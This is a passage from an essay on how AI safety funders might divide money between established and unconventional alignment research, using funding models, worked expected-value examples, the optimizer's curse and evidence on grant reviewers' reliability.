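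Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in 2025, gave another reason for restraint. He chose not to look for neglected technical ideas, partly because many grantmakers were already doing so. He listed calls for proposals from the UK AI Security Institute, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and an industry-backed fund. He recommended policy advocacy instead, which he considers much more neglected. A funder therefore can't assume that nobody else is searching for unusual ideas, although a call for proposals doesn't show that unusual applicants get money.

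### What Coefficient Giving already spends

Max Nadeau, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, replied to Braun that he could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the previous year for technical research that used mathematical methods to seek stronger guarantees of safety. These grants went to people who wanted to reduce misalignment risk and knew the LessWrong literature well. The total was more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund spends in a year. Nadeau thought this put a limit on how strongly funders could be discouraging ambitious work, but didn't think it settled the matter, and said Coefficient wanted to spend more.

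His narrow definition would probably leave out Byrnes's neuroscience work and self-other overlap, and it may include mathematical projects that aren't very speculative. The $40 million is therefore not a total for unconventional work, or a reliable measure of any part of it.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports much larger grants. Coefficient approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new organisation in which Geoffrey Irving leads rigorous alignment research. It also approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient made that decision within 12 days of the first conversation. The anonymous regrantor considers some of Resolution's work ambitious enough to matter for superintelligence.

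These grants make it hard to argue that the largest funder avoids ambitious research, but it may still neglect ambitious work by unknown researchers. Irving and Tsimerman are about as easy to trust as any researchers a funder could find, and the studies of science funding found that the penalty on novel work falls mainly on people without a strong reputation. A large grant to a famous mathematician is therefore weak evidence that an unknown theorist who needs $40,000 would get funded.

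### Hits, crowds and slot machines

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, set out the usual defence of long shots in *Hits-based Giving* (2016). A philanthropist, like an investor in start-ups, may get most of the value from a few enormous successes. Karnofsky was open to grants with more than a 90% chance of failure if the expected value was high enough. He also did not require strong evidence, expert agreement or a full written justification, because doing so would rule out many of the best opportunities.

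Under hits-based giving, a funder accepts a high rate of failure, but this doesn't determine how much to spend on unconventional agendas. Established agendas can also produce hits, and most unconventional ones would achieve little even if they succeeded. The comparison with start-ups is also imperfect, because an investor eventually learns which companies made money, whereas an alignment funder may never find out which grant reduced the risk.

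In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher modeled a community of scientists choosing between two methods for solving a problem. Each additional scientist raises a method's chance of success, but by less than the one before. If every scientist picks the more promising method, the community does worse than it would with some of them on the other. Kitcher found that a wish for credit can correct this, because a scientist on the less crowded method has a better chance of being credited with the solution.

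Alignment can't rely on that correction, since most researchers need a grant or a salary before they can compete for credit, and one philanthropic funder, Coefficient, supplies much of the money. Its choices determine the division of labour, so it has to plan that division to some extent. A small funder doesn't need a balanced portfolio of its own. It should ask what the whole field lacks, and if that is unconventional work, it may reasonably spend its entire budget on that work.

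In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Kevin Zollman models scientists who learn as they work. They test whichever of two methods currently looks better, share results with their contacts and update their beliefs. When everyone sees every result, the group agrees sooner, but a run of unlucky results is more likely to make everyone abandon the better method. Groups with fewer connections, or with more stubborn members, keep testing both methods for longer. Groups with too few connections and members who are too stubborn stay divided even after the evidence is good.

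Alignment looks like a well-connected community, with a few forums and a few funders, so Zollman's result gives some reason to protect dissenters, though not a very strong one. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that having fewer connections helps only on fairly hard problems, where the methods are close in quality and data is scarce. Alignment may fit that description, but nobody has measured whether it does.

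Zollman based his model on the bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". A gambler who doesn't know how often each machine pays must choose between playing the best one so far (exploitation) and trying the others (exploration). Suppose a funder has a fixed budget each year. Established work returns 1 unit of value a year, while an untested agenda has a 10% chance of returning 5 and otherwise returns nothing. A one-year trial of the agenda returns 0.5 units on average, half a unit less than established work. If the agenda turns out to be good, the funder gains 4 extra units in every later year. At a 10% chance, that is an expected gain of 0.4 units a year, so the trial is worthwhile if the funder has at least two more years in which to use the result.

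Funding a trial of a speculative agenda works only if the results show whether the agenda is promising. A gambler can see whether a slot machine paid out, but a year of agent foundations research may produce a theorem whose value nobody can judge. A funder that can't interpret the result learns much less from the trial.

### Agendas that fail together

AE Studio illustrates its case with a probability calculation. If 100 neglected approaches each have an independent 1% chance of being crucial, the probability that at least one is crucial is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 1,000 approaches, it is over 99%.

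This estimate depends heavily on the approaches being independent. Suppose instead that all 100 rest on one shared assumption, which has a 10% chance of being true, and that each approach has a 10% chance of being crucial if it is true. Each approach still has a 1% chance overall, but the probability that at least one is crucial drops from 63% to about 10%, and adding more approaches that rest on the same assumption can't raise it above 10%. About 10 independent approaches would give the same probability. If the 100 approaches were split into ten groups of ten, with each group resting on a separate assumption, the probability would be about 49%.

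Alignment agendas often share assumptions. Agent foundations and the learning-theoretic agenda both need a general theory of agents to arrive in time and to describe the systems that companies actually build. Three of the ten ideas on AE Studio's original list relied on brain–computer interfaces. Established agendas share assumptions too. Open Philanthropy pointed out that most techniques for making early transformative AI safe rely on the AI being unable to outsmart us completely. A funder that wants to diversify should therefore write down the assumption that, if false, would make each agenda it supports fail, and count how many different assumptions are on the list.

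### A worked example

Suppose other funders spend $190 million on established work and $10 million on unconventional work, and a new funder has $10 million to add. Suppose also that the value of each kind of work is its promise multiplied by the natural logarithm of the money spent on it, so each doubling of its budget adds the same value. Established work is then ten times as promising as unconventional work if, with equal budgets, an extra dollar spent on it would achieve ten times as much.

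The budgets aren't equal, however. The value of the next dollar is promise divided by current spending, which is 10/190 (about 0.05) for established work and 1/10 for unconventional work. The next dollar is therefore worth nearly twice as much in unconventional work, despite its lower promise. This advantage shrinks as the new funder spends more on unconventional work, and the split is best when the last dollar adds the same value to each. If established work is *r* times as promising, total unconventional spending should be $210 million / (*r* + 1). The new funder should supply whatever is missing beyond the existing $10 million, up to its whole budget.

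| How many times as promising established work is | Unconventional share of the new $10 million |
|---|---|
| 9.5 or less | $10 million |
| 10 | $9.1 million |
| 12 | $6.2 million |
| 15 | $3.1 million |
| 19 | $0.5 million |
| 20 or more | nothing |

When established work is ten times as promising, the best split achieves about 35% more than giving the whole $10 million to established work. That split puts nearly all the money into unconventional work, but if established work is 20 times as promising, the best split puts none there. Few people could say with any confidence which of the two ratios is right.

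The result depends on the logarithm as well. If value grew with the square root of spending, returns would diminish more slowly as budgets grew, and unconventional work would get nothing once established work was about 4.5 times as promising. The example also assumes that good proposals exist. An agenda with three researchers can't always find three more, and a funder that nearly doubles the money for unconventional work in one year may fund proposals far worse than the existing ones.

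The split in the example depends on promise relative to crowding, and the people quoted above disagree mostly about promise. The regrantor expects established work to fail against superintelligence, so its promise would be close to zero and moving the money would be justified even if the work weren't crowded. Shlegeris would presumably say that many unconventional agendas have so little promise that a small budget is already enough. Nadeau's $40 million is evidence only about crowding, so it doesn't give either of them a reason to change their mind.

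The logarithmic formula allows a rough check on Coefficient Giving's split. In 2025 Coefficient committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building. Subtracting Nadeau's $40 million leaves about $311 million, a ratio of roughly eight to one, so the formula would support the split if the work funded by the $311 million were about eight times as promising as the work in Nadeau's figure. The $351 million and $40 million cover different periods, and the larger figure includes much that isn't research. Counting the safety work that AI companies pay for themselves would make the established side far more crowded and strengthen the case for putting philanthropic money elsewhere.

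### Short timelines and cheap research labour

Many people in the field now expect transformative AI, meaning AI that radically changes society, within a few years. Dickens argues that research works best with long timelines and that timelines probably aren't long. This counts against agendas that need a decade of theory. In the worked example, suppose unconventional work has a 50% chance of arriving too late to be useful, and the original estimate of promise ignored this. Established work is then 20 times as promising as unconventional work, instead of 10 times, and the unconventional share falls from $9.1 million to zero.

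The bandit example gives a similar result. A one-year trial needed two more years to be worthwhile. If learning whether the agenda works takes two years, the trial gives up a full unit and needs three more years, so a funder who expects only four years in total should skip it.

Short timelines can also reduce the value of established work. If AI goes quickly from human level to far beyond it, methods that need the AI to be no smarter than its overseers will soon stop working. If that halves the promise of established work as well as unconventional work, the ratio returns to ten and the allocation returns to $9.1 million. If it halves only the promise of established work, the whole $10 million goes to unconventional agendas. To settle the split, a funder therefore needs a view on both when transformative AI will arrive and which methods would still work in the years afterward.

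A funder can also plan for more than one timeline. Coefficient Giving has one team that plans for transformative AI within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different timelines. Coefficient Giving also argues that organisations need time to hire and expand, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. The anonymous regrantor is interested in preparing for worlds in which timelines are longer and theorists have more time. A slow agenda can only help in those worlds if somebody keeps it going in the meantime.

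AI systems that do research cheaply also complicate the split, but only where they help one side more than the other. If they made all research cheaper by the same factor, the logarithmic formula would give the same split as before, because multiplying both budgets by a constant leaves their ratio unchanged.

AI labour could favour unconventional work. Agendas with one to five people are short of researchers, and AI could fill some of the gap. A funder could also test many unconventional ideas for the price of one. AI companies, meanwhile, might use the new labour mostly on established problems, which have clear measures of success. If that doubled the effective spending on established work in the example from $190 million to $380 million, unconventional work would still get some of the new money unless established work was at least 39 times as promising, rather than 20 times.

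On the other hand, clear measures of success also let an AI system check its own progress, so a dollar may achieve more on a benchmark for catching misbehaving models than on the question of what an agent is. AI can produce a lot of theory, but someone has to judge it, and few people can do that for agent foundations. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to its call for proposals, asked for research on when people could verify the alignment research that AI systems produce. Until there is a good answer, cheap AI labour probably helps unconventional agendas most where results are easy to check, for example where the work consists of proofs and specialists already agree on which theorems would matter.

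### A reserve, a separate competition or a single bar

The simplest way for a funder to put a rough split into practice is to reserve a fixed share of the budget, say 10%, for unconventional agendas. This protects them in years when established grantees have urgent requests, and spares staff from comparing agent foundations with AI control on one scale. But the funder may have to support weak proposals when there are few good ones, and applicants gain a reason to describe ordinary work as unconventional. Letting unspent money carry over to the next year would reduce the first problem but not the second.

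Funders can go further by running a separate competition with its own call, criteria and reviewers. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, set up a grant programme like this for underexplored approaches to AI safety. A separate call may reach people who would never apply to an ordinary one. But running a second competition takes staff time, and reviewers in the main one may start sending every unusual proposal to the smaller one, including those that deserved a large grant.

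With a single bar, the funder sets no quota and backs whatever has the highest expected value. This fits hits-based giving, and in theory it gives the best split, because the funder compares what the last dollar achieves on each side. In practice, the funder has to estimate small probabilities. An agenda is worth ten times as much if its chance of success is 1% rather than 0.1%, and usually nobody has the data to tell which is right. If reviewers respond to that uncertainty by scoring such proposals lower, speculative work will face a higher bar, even though nobody decided that it should.

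Open Philanthropy's 2025 call mixed these approaches. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and listed 21 research areas. It starred eight that it was especially eager to fund:

- inputs that make a model knowingly break its developers' rules
- tests of AI control
- hidden backdoors and other stress tests of alignment methods
- alternatives to adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave
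- experiments on models that pretend to be aligned
- hidden messages in models' written reasoning
- practical uses of a model's internal workings
- estimates of how often a model will misbehave when failures are too rare to find by sampling

Open Philanthropy announced a high bar for three other areas: more transparent model architectures, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence". It told applicants who were considering several areas to avoid these. The conceptual area included research on the nature of agency, so agent foundations faced the high bar. Deep learning theory did not, and the starred work on rare misbehaviour is close to what ARC does, so Open Philanthropy was not simply choosing experiments over mathematics.

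Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for the high bar. First, transparent architectures and conceptual work had "exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion" to their tractability, and moonshots had failed to make clear progress. Second, Open Philanthropy's staff might not be able to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. The organization also admitted that the whole list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew.

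A poor record is a fair reason to spend less on an agenda. The funder's own lack of expertise is not, because it isn't evidence about the agenda and the funder can look for someone who has the expertise. A funder that sets one high standard to cover both reasons can't tell later which of them led it to reject a proposal.

In the guide to its call, Open Philanthropy said it expected to consider planning grants of three or six months for moonshots. Applicants could use them to write out the idea in more depth, talk to advisers, find partners and occasionally run a small pilot. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that existing research directions might prove insufficient for superintelligence or rest on confused assumptions. Short planning grants are a sensible compromise for a funder that believes this but distrusts most of the alternatives, since even a few dozen would cost far less than expanding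 one wrong agenda to the size that interpretability reached.

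## Appraising an agenda that has no results yet

A young agenda gives funders little to judge, and public funders tend to wait. Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya found that the NIH is more likely to back ideas that are seven to ten years old than newer or older ones, according to Franzoni and Veugelers. An alignment funder that expects transformative AI within a few years can't wait that long, so it has to appraise the reasoning behind an agenda instead of its results.

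In a hypothetical proposal, two researchers ask for $400,000 to develop a theory of how neural networks acquire goals. They hope to predict, early in training, whether a model will end up pursuing something its developers didn't intend. They have posted an outline on a forum but have no results. The funder would pay $20 million if such a theory were guaranteed, and thinks the researchers have a 5% chance of producing it.

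A funder could appraise this proposal, or a real one like it, in six steps:

1. State the theory of impact.
2. Find its weakest step.
3. Name the cheapest test of that step.
4. Judge the people.
5. Check for harm, including faster progress in AI capabilities.
6. Ask what would happen without the grant.

### The weakest step and the cheapest test

In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy asked for only 300 words at first. It warned applicants that it might also ask them to connect their work to either the worry that AI agents of roughly human ability would escape human control or the worry that today's safety techniques would fail on far more capable systems. Anyone proposing a moonshot also had to explain how it would avoid or mitigate scheming, in which an AI hides its real goals until it can act on them. Having to write this down exposes missing steps quickly. The requirement is unfair to researchers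 who think the funder has misunderstood the danger, but the funder can fix that by letting them make the case for a different one.

In the example, the theory of impact has three steps:

- Networks acquire goals in a regular enough way for a theory to describe (20%).
- If so, the two researchers find the theory and confirm it in small models (50%).
- If they do, it also holds for the largest models, and developers use it (50%).

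Multiplying the three probabilities gives 5%, which is correct only if each was estimated assuming the earlier steps succeeded. Splitting an agenda into many steps can also make it look hopeless, since ten steps with an 80% chance each give only 11% overall. A reviewer should merge steps that would succeed or fail together, and add the chance of reaching the goal by another route.

The first step is the least likely to hold. Confirming it would raise the overall chance from 5% to 25%, whereas confirming that the researchers can find such a theory would raise it only to 10%. A cheap test might use simple games in which two different goals earn the same score during training. The researchers would write down which goal each small network will acquire, train the networks, and then change the games so that the two goals lead to different behavior. If their predictions were no better than chance,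 the funder would have learned a lot for a small part of the $400,000. Good predictions would be less conclusive, because a pattern in small networks may not hold in large ones.

*Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science* (Franzoni and Stephan, 2021) describes how the physicist Francis Halzen proposed in 1987 to use the deep ice at the South Pole to detect neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. The plan depended on the ice being clear, and nobody knew whether it was. In 1988 the US National Science Foundation gave his team $50,000 to study the ice, from a programme that didn't require outside review. The project eventually became the IceCube observatory, which has traced neutrinos to a source far outside the solar system.

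Halzen's team expected to find clear ice at a depth of about 500 metres, but it was about 1,000 metres deeper, so the team's first instrument ended up in ice full of bubbles. The team then realised that the misplaced instrument was an excellent detector of supernovae. A funder that rejected the whole idea because of the first disappointing result would have made a mistake, so it helps to ask in advance which results would rule out the agenda and which would only mean that it needs more work.

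Some researchers doubt that important ideas can always be tested easily. In the discussion of *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Adam Scholl said he had a hard time imagining Darwin, Carnot or Shannon describing their work as depending much on immediate feedback from existing systems. The research director of PIBBSS replied that he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon hadn't benefited from the industrial advances of their day. Both could be right, because Carnot had steam engines to think about, but a funder in 1824 could not have run a quick experiment to find out whether his theory of heat was worth funding.

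Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS, suggested in the same discussion that ideas have "readiness levels", as technologies do. PIBBSS would take ideas at levels 1 to 3 and develop them to levels 5 to 7, where there is some evidence for outsiders to assess. If applicants at the lowest levels can't name a test, a funder can ask for something smaller, such as a definition of "goal" precise enough to determine whether a given network has one. Applicants who can't say what they would try to make precise first probably need a planning grant or a collaborator before a $400,000 grant.

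### The people, the harm and the alternative

Once the funder has chosen a test, it knows which abilities to look for. Testing the theory of goals requires people who can train small networks carefully and will report a failed prediction. A long list of papers on another subject is weak evidence of either. Franzoni and Stephan point out that the NIH judges investigators largely on past success, which isn't the same as the chance that a given project will work.

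In *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, an anonymous regrantor prefers people they have seen doing good work to people with good applications. The regrantor likes applicants who have strong views of their own and who built something useful before asking for money, and screens out people who seem dishonest. They will fund friends and people they have worked with, but not partners. Working with someone probably gives a better picture of their skill and character than an application can. But a funder that relies on this will miss capable people it has never met, who already fare worst under ordinary selection.

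Science funders can usually ignore harm because in most fields, as Franzoni and Stephan note, a failed project leaves things as they were. Alignment funders can't, because even a successful project may do harm. A theory of how training shapes a network could help companies train more capable networks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is a precedent. It began partly as safety research and later helped make chatbots commercially successful. The regrantor has the same worry about theories of machine learning that lack a clear path to aligning superintelligence.

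A partial success could also do harm if it made a system look safe enough to release while a deeper problem remained. AE Studio, by contrast, counts a capabilities gain in a method's favour. The funder must choose between these views before scoring this step. It can then ask who would use the result first, whether it would add much to what companies already know, and whether the researchers could show it to safety teams before publishing.

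The last step is to compare the grant with what would happen otherwise. Another funder might pay, the researchers might continue more slowly in their spare time, or they might take jobs at an AI company. If they would otherwise do valuable work on AI control, the field gives up that work as well as the $400,000. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Ryan Kidd published his reasons for giving $25,000 and his reservations. He thought the money would change fairly little because PIBBSS already had a large budget, but he had seen large funders move away from this kind of research. He therefore gave the minimum the project needed, which left other donors time to consider it. He also admitted that he didn't know how to evaluate speculative basic research, and it would be useful for more funders to say so in writing.

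### Scoring value and probability separately

Like the scoring forms described earlier, a single impact score can hide a small chance of a large gain. NIH reviewers score a proposal on five criteria (significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment), then give it an overall impact score, weighing the criteria as they like. According to Franzoni and Stephan, a reviewer who expects a project to fail may never consider how much it would be worth if it succeeded.

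Under this proposal, reviewers enter a value and a probability separately, and the funder multiplies them. For experimental work, reviewers split the probability into the chance that there is something to find and the chance that the method would find it. They also estimate what else the project might produce, as the ice project produced a supernova detector. The form below applies the proposal to the example and adds questions about adoption, harm and the basis for the estimates.

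| Question for the reviewer | Answer in the example |
|---|---|
| What would success be? | A way to predict early in training which goals a model will acquire |
| How much would it be worth? | $20 million |
| How likely is it that such a theory exists? | 20% |
| If it exists, how likely are these researchers to find it? | 50% |
| If they find it, how likely is it to work on the largest models and win adoption? | 50% |
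| What else might they find, and how valuable and likely is it? | Better tests for small models, too minor to count |
| What harm might follow, and how large and likely is it? | Help with training more capable models, too small to count |
| What are the probabilities based on? | Guesses, after reading the outline |

A 5% chance of a $20 million gain has an expected value of $1 million. A funder that ranks proposals by expected value alone would treat this proposal as equal to a certain gain of $1 million. Franzoni and Stephan suggest ranking proposals this way in programmes meant to support risky work. An ordinary programme could also mark a proposal down for the spread of its possible outcomes.

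A funder that wants to count a second outcome should multiply each outcome's value by its probability and add the results. The working paper's formula adds another term for the case in which both happen, which seems to count that case twice. If both outcomes are certain and worth 10 each, the formula gives 40 instead of 20.

The last row of the form is easy to underrate. Franzoni and Stephan compare a method that has worked in about 20% of past cases with an untried method that the reviewer guesses has a 20% chance of working. The two get the same score, although most people would prefer the first. Franzoni and Stephan recommend that reviewers flag proposals whose chances are a guess, so the funder can handle them separately. If a proposal's value is clear and only its probability of success is unknown, the funder can pay for a feasibility test before committing to the rest.

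Most speculative alignment agendas would get that flag, so for them the form mainly records why a reviewer had doubts. Franzoni and Stephan describe its advantages as untested, so we don't know whether it leads to better choices. Reviewers can still defeat it, since someone who dislikes the theory of goals can enter 0.1% instead of 5%.

### Worth pursuing before it is worth believing

A theory with a 5% chance of being right may be worth pursuing, even though nobody should believe it. The philosopher Larry Laudan made this distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it central to his account of science. According to Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan’s Theory of Scientific Rationality*, Laudan held that it is rational to pursue a research tradition if it is progressing faster than any of its rivals. Progress means solving problems, and *In Praise of Truth and Substantive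 Rationality* explains that both the number of problems and their importance count. A new tradition that has solved a few problems quickly can therefore be worth pursuing, even though an older rival has solved far more.

The rule is useful for evaluating an agenda after two or three years of work. An agenda with no results has no rate of progress, and soon after the first result the rate will depend heavily on luck. The rule also favours agendas focused on easy problems, unless someone can judge how important each problem is. And if every funder followed it, all the money would go to a single agenda, which is the outcome Kitcher used his model to warn against. Von Eckardt criticised the rule with cognitive science in mind, when people still disputed whether the field was worth pursuing.

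Philosophers have proposed other criteria that depend less on a track record. *Rationally warranted promise* lists several, including Laurie Anne Whitt's requirement that an idea be empirically fertile and conceptually viable, and Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer's criterion of "potential coherence". In the example, a reviewer could ask whether two people using the researchers' definition of a goal could agree that a particular network has one. If they couldn't, the theory isn't ready for an experiment.

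Imre Lakatos offered a test for a research programme whose predictions have started to fail. In his account, a programme has a hard core of assumptions, which its supporters don't give up, and a protective belt of secondary assumptions, which they revise when a prediction fails. The programme is progressive if its revisions predict new and unexpected facts and some of those predictions prove correct. It is degenerating if the revisions only explain away failures.

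Suppose the theory of goals fails in the first small networks and the researchers say that those networks were too small. If they also predict the size at which the theory will start to work, and the prediction holds, the revision is progressive. The programme is degenerating if they only ask for bigger networks after each failure. A funder could apply this test today to agent foundations or brain-like AGI safety, which have years of revisions to examine. The test is harder to apply to pure mathematics, which doesn't predict facts. The nearest equivalent may be a theorem that helps with a problem its authors weren't working on.

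A degenerating programme can recover, so calling it degenerating doesn't prove that its core idea is false. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit the test is no guide to when to give up, because a scientist can always reply that recovery is near. Lakatos accepted that someone could rationally stay with a degenerating programme if they admitted its poor record, but he thought that research foundations should refuse to pay for it. That position is sensible where a researcher can continue without a grant. In alignment a refusal often ends the work, so a funder should be slower than Lakatos was to call a programme degenerating.

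For an agenda with no results, these tests can justify a rejection but not much else. A funder can reasonably turn down a proposal if its central concept makes no sense, or if its proponents can't name a prediction that a rival approach wouldn't also make. Several untested agendas will pass both tests, and Laudan and Lakatos give the funder no way to tell whether one of them has a 5% or a 0.5% chance of success.

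### The optimizer's curse

A funder that likes a speculative agenda has some reason to distrust its own enthusiasm, even if its estimates are unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option with the highest estimated value is, on average, worth less than its estimate. Every estimate contains some error, and the top option probably ranks first partly because its value was overestimated.

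If three options are equally good, the one the funder picks will fall short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With 30 options the shortfall is about two standard deviations, according to a passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Real differences between the options reduce the curse but don't remove it. When the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the funder picks the best one 73% of the time, but the pick still falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. The original paper gave this last figure as 0.22 because of an error in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

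The optimizer's curse is worse for speculative agendas because their estimates contain more error. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a choice among 30 projects, half of them well studied and half speculative. Both kinds were equally good on average, but the errors in the speculative estimates were four times as large. A speculative project had the highest estimate 93% of the time. Between the best-looking project of each kind, the one with the higher estimate was the wrong choice about 70% of the time. Ignoring speculative projects saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest estimate overall.

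Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what the funder would have expected of such a project before studying it:

corrected value = *α* × estimate + (1 − *α*) × prior

Here *α* = 1 / (1 + (*e*/*t*)²), where *e* is the spread of the errors and *t* is the spread of the projects' true values. In titotal's simulation the true values had a spread of 100 lives. The errors had a spread of 50 for well-studied projects, so *α* was 0.8, and 200 for speculative ones, so *α* was 0.2. After the correction, the simulated funder chose a well-studied project 90% of the time and was right 75% of the time.

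Much of this case against funding long shots depends on an assumption in titotal's simulation that the true values of speculative projects vary no more than those of ordinary ones. Hits-based giving assumes that they vary much more. If the spread for speculative projects were 400 instead of 100, *α* would be 0.8 for both, and speculative projects would deserve no larger discount than ordinary ones. Nobody has measured either spread for alignment research, and doing so would probably require a long record of grants and outcomes.

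The prior matters just as much. Suppose *α* is 0.2 for the $1 million estimate in the example. If the typical proposal of this kind is worth nothing, the corrected value is $200,000, half the cost of the grant. If the typical proposal is worth $250,000, the corrected value is $400,000 and the funder breaks even. A reader of *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* complained that it isn't obvious which prior to use. This is a serious problem for a new kind of research.

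titotal also warns against correcting twice. Errors that many projects share weaken the curse, and careful checking removes some of the errors before the funder chooses. The charity evaluator GiveWell already multiplies the measured benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13, because the evidence depends largely on one experiment. Adding a full correction for the optimizer's curse would penalise the same lucky result again.

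Rather than estimate *α*, a funder can more simply have someone look for mistakes in the few proposals it likes best, preferably someone who doesn't know how they ranked. It should expect its estimates for those proposals to fall. If the estimate for the theory of goals is 5% after this kind of check, the funder should use that figure without discounting it further for the curse.

### Refusals by other funders

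An agenda is also more doubtful if several experienced grantmakers have turned it down, because they may have noticed a problem that a newly interested funder has missed. This risk, which economists call adverse selection, is especially high for a funder that deliberately looks for neglected work, because it keeps choosing from what others have left.

The regrantor isn't worried, and writes that the opportunities major grantmakers pass up don't look like bad ones. A commenter replying to *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* considered the problem more carefully, arguing that a funder that favours neglected work while ignoring other people's judgement will find its grantees worse on average than it expected. But if funders defer too much, they count the same evidence repeatedly, and the field puts too much money behind views that may be mistaken. The commenter thought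 funders have to work out how much to defer.

How much a refusal by other funders should lower the estimate depends on how much more often they refuse bad agendas than good ones. Suppose other funders have already turned down the theory of goals. The funder thinks they would do so 50% of the time if the agenda would succeed and 85% of the time if it wouldn't. Among 1,000 proposals like this one, 50 would succeed, and other funders would refuse 25 of those. They would also refuse about 808 of the remaining 950. The chance that a refused proposal would succeed is therefore 25 in 833, or 3%. The expected value falls from $1 million to $600,000, which is still more than the $400,000 cost.

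Many refusals are probably less informative than this. In a crowded competition such as the Alignment Project, most proposals are rejected, whether good or bad. If a competition refuses 85% of sound agendas and 93% of the others, a refusal lowers a 5% chance that an agenda is sound only to 4.6%. Some funders never consider the idea, because they have no time or don't support that kind of work. Others refuse because their staff can't judge the work, as Open Philanthropy feared might happen with moonshots. A refusal for that reason reflects the evaluators' expertise and is only weak evidence about the agenda.

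Alignment funders also read the same forums and ask the same experts for advice. If two of them rejected the theory of goals after speaking to the same adviser, the funder now considering it has learned one person's opinion and should adjust its estimate only once. That estimate may also already reflect the refusals. If a reviewer arrived at 5% after hearing that "nobody takes this agenda seriously", lowering it to 3% because of the refusals would count them twice.

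The best way to learn why other funders refused an agenda is to ask them whether anyone read the full proposal, who advised them and what the main objection was. A specific objection is much more informative than the refusal alone, because the funder can check it against the agenda's weakest step. If the objection is sound, the funder should lower its estimate for that step, and if it is mistaken, the refusal should no longer count for much. Either way, once the funder has assessed the objection, it should stop marking the agenda down simply because others refused it.

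Refusals also affect the last step of the appraisal, where they can favour the grant. The calculation so far has assumed that nobody else would pay for the theory of goals. Suppose that before hearing of any refusals, the funder thought there was a 40% chance that someone else would. The agenda was then worth $1 million, but the grant would have added only 60% of that, or $600,000. Now that everyone else has refused, doubts about the agenda's quality have lowered its value to $600,000, but the grant is responsible for all of it, so the value of the grant is unchanged.

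### How fragile the answer is

The grant in the example breaks even at a 2% chance of success, since 2% of $20 million is $400,000. Small changes to the inputs move the estimate across that line:

| Change to the example | Chance of success | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.0% | $600,000 |
| The first estimate was 3%, not 5% | 1.8% | $360,000 |
| Two funders refused independently, each with the 50% and 85% rates | 1.8% | $360,000 |
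| Success is worth $13 million, not $20 million | 3.0% | $390,000 |
| Other funders would refuse 80% of sound agendas, not 50% | 4.7% | $940,000 |
| The first estimate already allowed for the refusals | 5.0% | $1 million |

Harm could also reverse the decision. The margin is only $200,000, so a 1% chance of causing $20 million in damage would eliminate it. The reviewer had treated harm as negligible.

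Few people can reliably tell a 3% chance from a 2% chance, so the funder shouldn't decide on this proposal by whether the estimate falls above or below the threshold. The calculation is more useful for deciding what to investigate. The answer can change depending on whether the two refusals were independent judgements, which the funder can find out with a couple of emails. The test on small networks would change the estimate far more than any further argument about the refusals. But the result still depends on the reviewer's first impression. Two careful people who started at 5% and 3% would reach opposite conclusions from the same facts, so the choice of reviewer may matter as much as the design of the form.

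## Choosing who decides: panels, individuals, lotteries or AI reviewers

In 2011 Nicholas Graves and colleagues measured how much a grant decision depends on who reads the proposal. They used the scores that Australian panels had given 2,705 applications to simulate the results with other reviewers. Haining Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, reports that 59% of the 620 winning applications would have lost in some of the simulations. Only 9% of all the applications won every time. In an older study of a different competition, the top-ranked proposal would have missed the cut-off 9% to 35% of the time, depending on which two reviewers read it.

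Panel meetings don't reliably fix this. When two randomly chosen panels scored the same 65 proposals, their scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues found in 2017 that discussion brought scores closer together within a panel but pushed them further apart between panels. Wang cites their 2018 study to support the point that disagreement between reviewers can be just noise.

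Averaging removes some of that noise. If reviewers' errors are independent, the average of four scores has half the error of a single score. In a study of 280 applications, the average score predicted the funding board's decision much better than any one reviewer's score did, and using more than four reviewers made little difference. The board could have been wrong, though. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the reviewers share, such as underrating agent foundations.

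### Agreement among alignment researchers

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, collected some of the most direct evidence on alignment reviewers while building a test of AI models' research judgement. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers reading each one. Before any discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched other researchers' preferences 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

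The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When a researcher reported strong confidence in a judgement, agreement with people outside the conversation rose to 68%, but these judgements made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. Agreement on the rest stayed close to chance.

The test may make alignment reviewers look worse than they are. One AI system wrote every proposal and filtered out the weaker ones, so the researchers had few hopeless proposals to agree on. They also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. *Reforming research funding* (Bornmann and Schweiger, 2025) cites evidence that reviewers can filter out flawed proposals but struggle to rank the good ones, which fits this result.

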